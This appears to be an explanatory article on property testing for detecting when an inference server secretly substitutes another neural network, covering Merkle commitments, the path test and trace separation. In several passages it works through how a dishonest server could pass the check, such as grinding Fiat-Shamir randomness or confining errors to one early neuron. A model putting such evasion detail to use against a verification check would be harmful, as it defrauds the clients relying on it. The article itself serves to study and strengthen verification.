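# Property testing of neural networks: detecting a substituted model from a few internal activations

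## Activations, traces and what a property test is

Property testing of neural networks is a family of methods for checking which network produced an answer by reading only a small part of the computation behind it. Usually, a customer pays to use a particular large model over the internet, but the model runs on somebody else's machine and the customer has no direct way to check that it produced the answer. However, a neural network computes millions of intermediate numbers as it produces an answer, and a different network given the same question generally computes different ones. The mathematics comes from property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science about judging huge objects from a few samples. Its use on this problem is recent. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that nobody had taken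 their approach in this setting before.

### The numbers a network leaves behind

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, joined by one-way connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that training fixes before anybody asks the network anything. On each query, each neuron outputs one number, its activation. To get it, the neuron takes the activation of every neuron that feeds into it, multiplies each by the weight on the connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function φ:

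$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_{i \in G_j} w_{ij}\, a_i\Big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $G_j$ is the set of neurons that feed into it (its parents), and $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from $i$ to $j$. A common choice of φ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a neuron whose two parents have activations 2 and 1, with weights 0.5 and −0.3. The sum is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, ReLU leaves it alone, and the activation is 0.7. Change the first weight to −0.5 and the sum becomes −1.3, so the activation is 0. (Many networks also add a constant to the sum. The formula covers this if one treats the constant as the weight of an extra parent whose activation is always 1.)

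Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer holds the query encoded as numbers, each later layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, and the last layer holds the output. A network with $L$ layers is therefore a chain of functions applied in order, $f = f^{(L)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$. Modern language models include steps that the neuron formula does not describe exactly, such as attention, which multiplies activations together. A tester only needs each step to compute later numbers from earlier ones by a fixed rule, which these steps also do.

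The trace is the list of all activations of a network on one query, from input to output. Its last part is the output layer, which contains the network's answer. Apart from rounding, the weights and the query determine the trace completely. Even a model that is small by current standards has a long trace. For Llama-2-7B, an openly available language model with 7 billion weights, the part of the trace that Anchuri and colleagues' protocol records is 192 tables of 64 by 4,096 numbers, or about 50 million numbers for one query.

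### Why anyone would swap the model

M denotes the verified model, which is the network the client is paying for. The server, the party that runs the network, may instead run a substitute network M̃ and return its answer as M's. The most obvious motive is cost. A smaller model, or a quantised copy of M (one with its weights rounded to fewer bits), is cheaper to run, while the client still pays full price. The server may also prefer a model with its safety training removed, because such a model refuses fewer requests. And a server whose certified model was trained only on licensed data may have a better model trained on data it had no right to use.

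A provider may swap models for reasons other than fraud. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider under heavy load may reroute requests to a less busy variant, which still ruins any measurement a researcher makes through the service. Swaps also seem to happen in practice. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identifies 17 "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the requests go, and directly audits 24 endpoints. It uses the term "deceptive model claim" only for endpoints sold under one model's name whose behaviour matches the fingerprint of another.

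Most clients can't check an answer by running M on the same query and comparing, because they don't have a machine that can run M and are paying someone else to run it. They could instead rely on a cryptographic proof that the server carried out every step correctly, but such proofs are slow. Anchuri and colleagues cite about 15 minutes for one answer from a model with 13 billion weights.

The answers themselves carry limited information about the model. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four language models from the text of their own 8-bit quantised copies, and accuracy stayed between 48 and 52 per cent, no better than chance. Cruder substitutions are easier to detect. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly send a service simple multiple-choice prompts (pick a letter, a number, a colour) and compare the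 frequencies of the replies with those from a trusted source of the advertised model. Using five prompts and 250 requests, they achieved high detection rates across 240 pairings of advertised model and substitute. An audit cost less than five US cents on the four models they priced.

This is a good test, and unlike a test on activations, it needs no cooperation from the server. However, its verdict covers 250 requests to a service, and the client may care about one particular answer. A server that recognises the audit prompts can send those to M and everything else to M̃. Miao and colleagues also found that their test can reject a service that runs the same model under a different configuration. A trace belongs to a single answer and holds far more numbers than the answer does, but a client would not want to read all 50 million of them.

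### Judging an object too large to read

Property testing, a field that dates from the late 1990s, deals with this kind of difficulty. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) describes its classical form, in which an object, such as a long string or a big graph, is too large to read in full. The tester can access the object only through an oracle, which answers queries about single locations, such as the value of entry 4,017 or whether an edge joins two given points. The distance between two objects is usually the Hamming distance, which counts the places where they differ. A test's efficiency is measured by the number of queries it makes.

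A tester needs only a few questions because it only has to distinguish objects that have the property from objects that are far from having it. An object is far from having the property if a sizeable fraction of its entries would have to change for it to have the property. The tester may accept or reject anything in between. The usual standard is to accept objects that have the property, and reject those that are far from having it, with probability at least 2/3 in each case. The number 2/3 is a convention, because repeating the test can make the probability of error as low as desired.

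The basic example is a string that should consist entirely of zeros. The tester picks $k$ positions at random, independently of one another, reads them, and rejects if any of them holds something other than zero. A string of zeros always passes. Now suppose that a fraction $p$ of the entries is wrong. One draw misses the wrong entries with probability $1-p$, and all $k$ draws miss them with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the test catches the string with probability

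$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.1$, 11 draws are enough for the conventional success probability of 2/3. A 95 per cent probability requires 29 draws, since $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$. The number of draws doesn't depend on the length of the string, so 29 are enough for a thousand entries or 50 million.

The formula also shows why the tester needs the promise that a bad string is far from a good one. At $p = 0.01$, a 95 per cent chance of finding a wrong entry takes 299 draws. If only one entry in a million is wrong, the same chance takes about three million random draws, and reading the whole string would be quicker. A tester that takes a few evenly distributed samples will almost always miss a fault in one place, however the samples are analysed. Whether a test on activations works therefore depends on how widely a substitute's differences spread through the trace, which has to be determined by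 examining networks.

The term "property testing" is also used for a different problem with neural networks. Czumaj and Sohler query a network's weights to test whether it computes a given function on all, or nearly all, inputs. They call a network far from a function if one would have to change more than a fraction ε of the network to get one that disagrees with the function on less than a fraction δ of the inputs. For simple ReLU networks, they can test for any nearly constant function with a number of queries that does not grow with the network, even though deciding exactly whether such a network always outputs 0 is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known and most experts expect none. Their result concerns a network as a whole, and a client cannot learn from it which network produced a particular answer.

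### Two ways for networks to differ

There are two ways to define "far" for traces. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, separates functional similarity from representational similarity. Functional similarity compares two networks' outputs on the same inputs, using either their answers or the probabilities they assign to the possible answers. Representational similarity compares their activations at some layer on the same inputs. The client cares about the functional difference, but the tester reads activations and so measures something closer to the representational one. To connect the two, the tester has to assume that, with high probability, outputs that are far apart come with traces that are far apart. Anchuri and colleagues call this assumption trace separation.

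A client could not use the measures in the survey as tests, because they compare networks over a whole set of inputs and most of them ignore differences that researchers regard as harmless. For example, shuffling the neurons within a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged, and most representational measures score the two versions as identical. A tester who reads the activation at a fixed location would see two different numbers and reject. Reading raw activations is therefore stricter than comparing representations, and a network can fail the test while giving the same answers as M. Anchuri and colleagues report that they searched this literature for a measure that could detect a difference from a few samples, found none, and built their own test.

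### Fixing the trace before the draw

Textbook property testing assumes an honest oracle, but here the server answers the queries and may be dishonest. If it learned which locations the tester wanted before settling on a trace, it could make up plausible values for those alone. A commitment prevents this by fixing the trace first, and the standard tool is the Merkle tree. The server puts each entry of the trace through a hash function, which turns any data into a short string in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. It hashes these strings together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one string remains, the root. The server sends the root to the tester along with the answer, and only then does the tester choose locations at random. For each location, the server reveals the value and the neighbouring hashes on the way up the tree,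 about 20 of them for a trace of a million entries. The tester recomputes the root from these and checks that it matches the one the server sent, which it won't if the server has changed the value. The weights are also too many for the client to store, so a trusted party publishes the root for M's weights once, after training, and the server reveals individual weights with the hashes needed to check them against that root. Anchuri and colleagues measured 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a trace on Llama-2-7B. A commitment doesn't show that the trace is correct, only that the server hasn't changed the revealed values since committing to them.

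### Checking the trace or recomputing it

The tester knew the correct value of every entry in the string of zeros, but it does not know the correct value of $a_j$ in a trace, because computing it requires running M up to that point. There are two ways around this.

One way is to check the claimed trace against M's weights. The tester reads a claimed activation, the claimed activations of its parents and the weights between them, then uses the neuron formula to recompute the activation. The difference between the claimed and recomputed values is the local residual. This check suits a client with a laptop because it doesn't require running M. Anchuri and colleagues' path test repeats it along a random chain of neurons from the output back to the input. The other way is to recompute M on the same query, on a machine that the tester trusts, and compare a few values with the server's. *Activation-DiFR*,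 a method from *DiFR* (2025), does this with short fingerprints that both sides compute from their activations. The tester must be able to run M, but an auditor with the hardware can rerun a small share of a provider's traffic.

The formula $1-(1-p)^k$ applies to independent draws in both cases, but $p$ has a different meaning in each. If the tester recomputes the activations, $p$ is the fraction of the server's values that differ from M's true ones. If the tester checks against the weights, $p$ is the fraction of neurons whose claimed value does not follow from the claimed values of their parents, which can be far smaller. Suppose a server alters one activation in an early layer and then computes everything after it correctly with M's weights. Almost every later value may now be wrong, and the recomputing tester would notice at once. The tester with only the weights would have to sample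 the altered neuron, because it is the only one in the trace whose value is inconsistent with its parents.

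## Why models with different outputs must have different traces

The output layer is part of the trace, so two networks that give different outputs on a query also have different traces. Anchuri and colleagues define the answer as a fixed function of certain entries of the trace, so a server that commits to a trace also commits to an answer. If the answer is wrong, at least one of those entries differs from the corresponding entry in M's trace.

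That guarantee is too weak for a tester who samples, since random draws almost always miss a single wrong entry. The tester needs to know how many entries differ, and also by how much, because rounding can hide a small difference.

In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues make the stronger claim that when two networks' outputs are dissimilar, their representations must be dissimilar at some layer, unless differences in the final classification layer fully explain the difference in outputs. Anchuri and colleagues quote this sentence in support of their method but leave out the exception. The omission matters because some substitutes differ from M in exactly that layer. Even where the claim applies, the tester cannot infer from it how large the dissimilarity is or how many neurons show it.

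### How a wrong output forces a local residual

A short calculation gives a size. Write $\tilde{a}_l$ for the list of activations that the server claims for layer $l$, and $a_l$ for the list that M would really produce. Both start from the query, which the client knows, so $\tilde{a}_0 = a_0$. For a whole layer at once, the local residual is

$$r_l = \tilde{a}_l - f^{(l)}(\tilde{a}_{l-1}).$$

The error in layer $l$ then has two parts:

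$$\tilde{a}_l - a_l = r_l + \big[f^{(l)}(\tilde{a}_{l-1}) - f^{(l)}(a_{l-1})\big].$$

The residual is the error that enters at this layer. The bracket is the error from the previous layer after M's weights have acted on it. The layer's Lipschitz constant $K_l$, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, limits how much that earlier error can grow. For a ReLU layer, $K_l$ is at most the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector, because ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers, as *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) does, gives only an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

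With $\|\cdot\|$ for the ordinary length of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), this gives

$$\|\tilde{a}_l - a_l\| \le \|r_l\| + K_l\,\|\tilde{a}_{l-1} - a_{l-1}\|.$$

Applying the inequality layer by layer, from the query to the output, gives the bound:

$$\|\tilde{a}_L - a_L\| \le \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big(\prod_{k=l+1}^{L} K_k\Big)\,\|r_l\|.$$

If every residual is zero, the right-hand side is zero and the output is M's. So a server that claims a wrong output must have a nonzero residual in some layer, and the bound gives a minimum size for the largest one. For example, with three layers that each have $K = 2$, the output error is at most $4\|r_1\| + 2\|r_2\| + \|r_3\|$. If all three residuals were below 0.1, the error would be below 0.7, so an output error of 0.7 requires a residual of at least 0.1 in some layer.

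A small network shows that one can't improve on this. Let each of the three layers be a single neuron with weight 2. On the query 1, the true trace is 2, 4, 8. To claim an output of 8.7, the server can submit 2.1, 4.3, 8.7. M's weights turn 1 into 2, 2.1 into 4.2 and 4.3 into 8.6, so the residual at each layer is 0.1. The server could instead submit 2.175, 4.35, 8.7, which has a residual of 0.175 in the first layer and none afterwards, or 2, 4, 8.7, which has a single residual of 0.7 in the last layer. An early error can be smaller, and so easier to hide, because M's weights double it at each later layer.

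### What the bound lacks

The guarantee is much weaker in deep networks than in the three-layer example. If all $L$ layers have the same constant $K$, an output error $E$ guarantees a residual of at least $E/(1 + K + \dots + K^{L-1})$. With 32 layers and $K = 2$, the sum is about 4.3 billion, so an output error of 0.7 guarantees a residual of only about $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$. Anchuri and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B in 16-bit arithmetic, which keeps about three significant digits, so no tester could tell such a residual from rounding. The bound depends heavily on $K$, and for the same 32 layers and output error it rises to 0.0035 at $K = 1.1$ and 0.022 at $K = 1$.

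$K$ is also hard to determine for a language model. The Lipschitz constant describes the worst case over all inputs and directions, and actual errors rarely align with the worst direction in every layer. Attention multiplies activations together, and a product has no single Lipschitz constant unless the size of its inputs is limited. For these models, one would have to measure a constant that holds only over the activations that actually occur.

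The exponential factor may be less of a problem than it looks. The most similar published bound comes from research on pruning, which shrinks a network by setting some of its weights to zero. *Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon* (Dong and colleagues, 2017) proves that the output error of a pruned network is at most the sum of the errors that pruning introduces in each layer, each multiplied by the product of the norms of all later layers. The theorem uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. The paper points out that the later layers enlarge the output by the same product, so the error relative to the output stays manageable.

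This holds exactly for the three-neuron chain. Residuals of 0.1 are 5, 2.5 and 1.25 per cent of the true activations 2, 4 and 8, and these percentages add up to the relative output error, 0.7/8 or 8.75 per cent. In a chain of 32 such neurons, the same relative output error would still force a relative residual of about 0.27 per cent somewhere, which 16-bit numbers are precise enough to represent. However, a wide layer may behave differently. The error may lie along a direction that the weights stretch a lot, while the activations lie along directions that they barely stretch. The error then grows faster than the activations, and the argument fails. I would treat the argument as a reason for hope about real networks, but not as a guarantee.

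The other gap is more serious for a sampling test. The bound limits the length of the residual vector but not how many neurons contribute to it. A layer of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 activations at each position in the text. A residual of length 0.1 could come from a single neuron that is off by 0.1, which one random draw from the layer finds with probability 1/4,096. It could also come from all 4,096 neurons, each off by about 0.0016. Every draw would then land on an inconsistent neuron, but the tester might attribute each mismatch to rounding.

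A better-known family of bounds starts from the weights. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, wanted to estimate how well a trained network does on data it has not seen, and for that they had to limit how far its output can move when all its weights change slightly. *Generalization Bounds for Magnitude-Based Pruning via Sparse Matrix Sketching* (2023) uses a bound of the same type. For a ReLU network with weight matrices $W_l$, a changed copy with matrices $W_l + U_l$ and a query of length at most $B$, it has the form

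$$\text{output error} \le e\,B\,\Big(\prod_{l=1}^{L}\|W_l\|\Big)\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\|U_l\|}{\|W_l\|},$$

where $e \approx 2.718$ and the norms are spectral. The product is the same one as before, and the sum adds up the relative changes in the weights. The bound holds only if no layer changes by more than a fraction $1/L$ of its norm, about 3 per cent for 32 layers.

Equivalently, a substitute whose outputs are far from M's must have noticeably different weights in some layer. But the tester never sees the substitute's weights, so a bound on the residuals is more useful to it. When a server submits the substitute's real trace, the residual at a ReLU layer is at most $\|U_l\|$ times the length of the layer's input. Small weight changes therefore guarantee small residuals, but large changes can also leave small residuals if they act mostly on directions in which this query's activations have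 small components.

### The definition of trace separation

Since the algebra doesn't give the tester enough, Anchuri and colleagues assume what is missing. Draw a verified model $M$, a substitute $\tilde{M}$ and a query $q$ at random, each from its own distribution, and write $T$ and $\tilde{T}$ for the traces of the two networks on $q$. The distributions have the trace separation property with parameters $\delta_{\text{out}}$, $\delta_{\text{trace}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{sep}}$ if

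$$\Pr\Big[\,\Delta\big(M(q),\tilde{M}(q)\big) \ge \delta_{\text{out}} \;\Rightarrow\; \Delta\big(T,\tilde{T}\big) \ge \delta_{\text{trace}}\Big] \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon_{\text{sep}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ stands for two distance functions, one for outputs and one for traces.

The threshold $\delta_{\text{out}}$ sets how wrong an answer must be for the property to apply. The property doesn't cover slightly wrong answers, which Anchuri and colleagues argue many applications can tolerate. Whether an error counts as slight depends on the distance used. Answering "wolf" instead of "dog" is a minor error under a distance based on word meanings, but a full error under one that only checks whether the class is correct.

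The threshold $\delta_{\text{trace}}$ is how far apart the traces must then be. With the ordinary Euclidean distance over the whole trace, the property is trivially true because the output is part of the trace, so the traces are always at least as far apart as the output layers. The property therefore holds for any networks with $\delta_{\text{trace}} = \delta_{\text{out}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{sep}} = 0$. It is nontrivial only with a distance that is large when many entries differ, such as the fraction of entries that are off by more than rounding.

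The last parameter, $\varepsilon_{\text{sep}}$, is the share of draws in which the implication may fail. The probability is taken over the whole implication, so a draw in which the two outputs are close counts as a success whatever the traces are. Suppose a substitute agrees with M on 99 per cent of queries and gives far-off answers on the remaining 1 per cent, which are the only queries that matter to the client. The property then holds with $\varepsilon_{\text{sep}} = 0.01$ even if the traces are almost identical on every one of those queries.

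The procedure Anchuri and colleagues propose for estimating the parameters avoids this problem. It runs M and a substitute on a large set of queries and records two numbers for each: the distance between the outputs before they are converted into probabilities, and the average absolute difference per neuron between the traces. For each candidate value of $\delta_{\text{out}}$, it keeps only the queries whose outputs are at least that far apart and sets $\delta_{\text{trace}}$ to the value that the trace difference exceeds on all but a share $\varepsilon_{\text{sep}}$ of them. The failure rate is therefore a share of the wrong answers, which is what a client would want. The procedure also discards candidates whose trace threshold is no larger than a noise floor of 0.0001.

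They recommend repeating this with five to ten substitutes and keeping the smallest thresholds found. The smallest value is the cautious choice for $\delta_{\text{trace}}$, but for $\delta_{\text{out}}$ the cautious choice seems to be the largest. If one substitute's traces separate only once its outputs are 5 apart, using a threshold of 2 from another substitute would wrongly imply that the first one's traces also separate when its outputs are between 2 and 5 apart.

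The scope of this definition depends on the distributions. In the simplest case, each model distribution contains one network, say a model trained on licensed data in the first and a rival trained on forbidden data in the second, and only the query is random. A distribution can also cover every network that a given training procedure would produce from any dataset on a list. The definition can't cover every possible substitute, because somebody can always build one that breaks the property.

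Trace separation alone doesn't give a working test, because traces can be far apart while nearly every local residual is zero, as with the server that alters one early activation. Substituting a model can have the same effect. *Preserving Deep Representations In One-Shot Pruning* (2024) describes how pruning one layer changes the inputs of every later layer, although those layers keep their original weights. If the server runs a copy of M with only the first layer pruned, its trace can differ from M's almost everywhere, but all the nonzero residuals are in the first layer. Anchuri and colleagues therefore also require the test to reject far-apart traces with high probability.

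### Networks that share everything but the last layer

The simplest network that breaks the property is a copy of a classifier M in which the weights into the two output neurons, "dog" and "cat", are swapped. On a photo where M outputs 5 for dog and 1 for cat, the copy outputs 1 for dog and 5 for cat. The copy gives the opposite answer on every photo, but its hidden activations are identical to M's because the weights that produce them are identical. The two traces therefore differ in only two numbers, however long they are. When the copy's trace for this photo is checked against M's weights, the residual is 4 at each output neuron and zero everywhere else.

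Klabunde and colleagues exclude this case with their proviso about the final classification layer, but it also arises in practice. *Protecting Deep Learning Model Copyrights with Adversarial Example-Free Reuse Detection* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the common ways of reusing a trained network. One is transfer learning, which replaces the last layer with a new one for a new task. Another, which the paper calls retraining, resets the weights of the last layer and then trains the network briefly, sometimes with part of it frozen. If the developer freezes everything below the last layer, the new network has the same hidden activations as M on every query.

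In this case the whole discrepancy is in the output neurons, so a tester can catch it by always checking them but will almost certainly miss it by sampling uniformly from the trace. Averages can also mislead, because the estimation procedure drops layers in which the two networks' activations have nearly the same distribution before averaging the rest. If only the output layer remains, the average covers just two neurons, each differing by 4 between the networks, and the traces appear very far apart.

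The separation value, which Anchuri and colleagues measure in their experiments, has the opposite problem. For each layer, it compares the result of applying M's weights to M's activations from the previous layer with the result of applying the same weights to the substitute's activations from that layer. The dog and cat networks have identical activations in every hidden layer, so the separation value is zero at every layer, including the last. The local residual at the last layer is 4 because it uses the substitute's claimed output. The two quantities also differ for the pruned copy, which can have separation values above zero in later layers where its residuals are exactly zero. A measured separation value is therefore evidence about how far apart two traces are, but only indirect evidence about what a residual check would find.

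### Different traces for the same function

Models with different outputs must have different traces, but the converse is false. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes two ways to change the activations of a ReLU network without changing what it computes.

Reordering the neurons within a hidden layer can change a model's activations without changing its output. Most representational measures ignore this reordering. Suppose two hidden neurons have activations 3 and 5 and feed an output neuron with weights 1 and 2, so the output is 3 + 10 = 13. If we swap the two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the activations become 5 and 3 and the output weights become 2 and 1, but the output is still 13. A hidden layer with $n$ neurons has $n!$ orderings, which is about $10^{89}$ for 64 neurons.

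The other operation is rescaling. For any positive number $c$, ReLU satisfies $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and its added constant by 10 therefore makes its activation ten times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change. In the example, the first neuron's activation rises from 3 to 30, its outgoing weight falls from 1 to 0.1, and it still contributes 3 to the output. This works only in hidden layers, because no later layer could undo a change of scale in the output. Kutomanov also cites a result that these two operations and their combinations are the only linear changes that pass through ReLU in this way. Rescaling relies on this property of ReLU, while reordering works with any activation function that acts on each neuron separately.

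Rescaling also changes the minimum residual that the Lipschitz bound guarantees. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) uses rescaling to give every layer of a ReLU network the same spectral norm without changing the function. Rescaling can also make the norms unequal. On positive queries, the three-neuron chain with weights 2, 2, 2 computes the same function as chains with weights 8, 1, 1 or 1, 1, 8. An output error of 0.7 forces a residual of at least 0.1 in the 2, 2, 2 chain, 0.23 in the 8, 1, 1 chain and 0.04 in the 1, 1, 8 chain, so the absolute size of a residual means little on its own. Relative residuals are safer to compare because they must add up to at least 8.75 per cent in all three chains.

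These symmetries cause little difficulty for a client, because the published weights fix one order and one scale, and an honest server only has to use them. Even a server that runs a reordered copy of M could restore the published order before committing to the trace.

Training alone produces a similar mismatch. Luan and colleagues report, from earlier studies, that two networks with the same structure, training data and settings can have very different values at corresponding neurons if they start from different random weights. Some of this difference is surely due to numbering, since nothing in training makes neuron 12 of one network do the job of neuron 12 of another. But numbering can't explain all of it, because independently trained networks also differ at the output layer, where the order of the classes is fixed. Luan and colleagues compared networks at that layer in a preliminary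 experiment. They took four original models, each with 8 reused copies and 40 independently trained networks for the same task, and ran them on 1,000 ordinary inputs. The independently trained networks were further from the original than the reused copies were.

This is better news for a tester who faces an unrelated substitute than for one who faces a modified copy of M. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that no theorem establishes trace separation, and they think its absence may be a sign that the result is hard to prove. If the distance counts how many entries differ, such a theorem cannot hold for all pairs of networks with the same architecture, because the dog and cat classifiers are a counterexample. A proof would have to use some fact about how training shapes networks and show that differences spread over many neurons. For now, the values of $\delta_{\text{out}}$, $\delta_{\text{trace}}$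 and $\varepsilon_{\text{sep}}$ can only come from measurements on particular models and queries.

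## Checking one random path from output to input

Trace separation concerns the distance between the claimed trace and M's true trace, but a client that can't run M can only compute local residuals. The client therefore has to infer something about the whole trace from inconsistencies between neighbouring neurons.

### Recomputing a single neuron

The simplest test picks one neuron at random from the whole trace, recomputes its activation from its parents' claimed activations using M's weights, and rejects if the local residual is not zero.

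The probability that this test rejects a trace is the fraction of neurons with a nonzero residual, which can be tiny. In the copy of M with the "dog" and "cat" outputs swapped, only two neurons are inconsistent, even if the network has millions. In a copy with one of 32 equally wide layers pruned, at most one neuron in 32 is inconsistent. Anchuri and colleagues decided against this test and instead check a chain of neurons with one in every layer.

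A chain through 32 layers takes 32 checks, so it should be compared with 32 independent checks of single neurons drawn at random from the whole trace. Suppose every neuron in one layer is inconsistent, and no others are. The independent checks all miss that layer with probability $(31/32)^{32} \approx 0.36$, while the chain always passes through it. The chain also catches the dog-and-cat copy every time, because it starts at an output neuron and both output neurons are inconsistent. However, it has almost no advantage when only one neuron in a layer of width $N$ is inconsistent. The chain finds that neuron with probability $1/N$, and the 32 independent checks find it with nearly the same probability.

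### The path test, step by step

The path test runs as follows:

1. The server runs a network on the query, commits to the trace, and sends the root of the commitment along with the claimed output.
2. The client replies with random numbers, which determine the path.
3. The path starts at a random output neuron. The server reveals that neuron's claimed activation, the claimed activations of all its parents, and M's weights on the connections.
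4. The client checks these values against the two roots (one for the trace, one for M's weights), applies the neuron formula and compares the result with the claimed activation.
5. The path moves to a random parent and repeats the check there, and so on until the parents are the input neurons.
6. The client accepts if the equation holds at every neuron on the path.

In a fully connected network, every neuron in one layer is a parent of every neuron in the next, so a random parent is a random neuron from the previous layer, and the path is one independent draw per layer. In a network with sparser connections, the path includes only neurons that can influence the chosen output.

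The algorithm printed by Anchuri and colleagues needs two repairs. They number the layers from 1 at the input to $d$ at the output, but the printed test checks the equation only in layers $d-1$ down to 1. This skips the output neuron and includes an input neuron, which has no parents. A literal implementation would accept the dog-and-cat copy every time. The numbering is probably a slip, because they describe the test in words as checking every neuron on the path.

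The printed test also never compares the input layer with the client's query, so a server could run M honestly on some other query and pass every check. The comparison is clearly intended, because the paper describes a cheating server as having to produce a trace with the correct input, and it includes the comparison in a separate protocol for disputes between two servers. The client must also read the output layer and confirm that it gives the claimed answer. For a language model, that layer has one number for every token in the vocabulary.

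The client must choose the random numbers after the server has committed. Cryptographers often save a round of messages by computing the random numbers from the commitment with a hash function, but a server could then try different false traces until it got a path that passes the check. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured this attack on a related protocol, where one attempt on the small language model GPT-2 took 12.5 milliseconds. If a random path would catch a server 999 times in 1,000, then at 5.8 milliseconds per commitment the server would need about six seconds on average to find a commitment that passes. Anchuri and colleagues leave a secure version without the extra message as an open problem.

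### A toy network

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to show how the test can fail. On the query $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 2$, the verified model M computes

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 3, \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) = 1, \qquad y = h_1 + 2h_2 = 5.$$

The substitute differs in one weight. It computes $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(2x_2 - x_1) = 3$, and so outputs $y = 3 + 6 = 9$. The server submits the substitute's real trace:

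| Neuron | M's true value | Claimed value | Recomputed with M's weights from the claimed parents | Local residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| $y$ | 5 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The path starts at $y$, the only output neuron. The client reads the claimed values of its parents, $h_1$ and $h_2$, which are both 3. Using M's weights, 1 and 2, it computes $3 + 2 \cdot 3 = 9$. This matches the claimed output, so the check passes, although 9 is almost twice the correct answer. The path then moves to $h_1$ or $h_2$ with equal probability. At $h_1$, the client computes $1 + 2 = 3$, which matches the claim, and accepts the trace. At $h_2$, it computes $2 - 1 = 1$, which doesn't match the claimed 3, and rejects. One random path therefore detects the substitute with probability $1/2$.

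The single-neuron test would catch the substitute one time in three. A tester who could run M would find two of the three computed values wrong, $h_2$ and the output. The output passes the path test because the substitute computed it from the wrong $h_2$ with M's own weights, so the only inconsistency is at $h_2$. If the server had changed $h_2$ to 3 but left $y$ at 5, the output check would have failed too, since $3 + 2 \cdot 3$ is not 5.

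### From a good test to a guarantee

Anchuri and colleagues build their guarantee from trace separation and a property of the test. Write $T$ for M's true trace on a query $q$ and $\tilde{T}$ for the claimed one. A test is $\varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$-good for a distance $\Delta$ and a threshold $\delta$ if two conditions hold for every model M, every query and every claimed trace:

- the test always accepts $T$;
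- $\Pr\big[\Delta(T, \tilde{T}) \ge \delta \text{ and the test accepts } \tilde{T}\big] \le \varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$.

The probability in the second condition is over the test's own random choices.

Their theorem combines the two properties. Suppose the distributions of models and queries have the trace separation property with parameters $\delta_{\text{out}}$, $\delta_{\text{trace}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{sep}}$, and the test is $\varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$-good for the threshold $\delta_{\text{trace}}$. Then, with probability at most $\varepsilon_{\text{sep}} + \varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$, a substitute's output is at least $\delta_{\text{out}}$ from M's and the test still accepts the substitute's real trace.

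The proof is a union bound, which means that the probability of either of two events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Let $F$ be the event that the outputs are far apart and the test accepts. Whenever $F$ happens, the traces are either close or far apart:

$$\Pr[F] \le \Pr\big[F \text{ and } \Delta(T,\tilde{T}) < \delta_{\text{trace}}\big] + \Pr\big[F \text{ and } \Delta(T,\tilde{T}) \ge \delta_{\text{trace}}\big].$$

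In the first term, far-apart outputs come with close traces. Trace separation allows that with probability at most $\varepsilon_{\text{sep}}$. In the second term, the test accepts a trace that is far from M's. A good test does that with probability at most $\varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$ for every fixed pair of models and query, so the same limit holds when one draws them at random. With $\varepsilon_{\text{sep}} = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{tst}} = 0.05$, the total is at most 0.06. (This bounds the chance that a far-off output occurs and gets through, which is a weak guarantee if far-off outputs are rare to begin with.)

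### Far traces with one inconsistent neuron

The theorem is correct, but the path test does not satisfy the theorem's second condition for any useful value of $\varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$. A good test must reject every far trace with high probability. In the toy network, the claimed trace is wrong at two of the three computed neurons, which is far by any reasonable measure. The path test still accepts it half the time, so $\varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$ is at least 0.5.

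This can be much worse in larger networks. If a substitute differs from M only in one neuron of an early layer that is 4,096 neurons wide, a single random path misses the inconsistency with probability 4,095/4,096, however far the error has spread. For this network, the theorem guarantees only that the error is below a bound close to 1.

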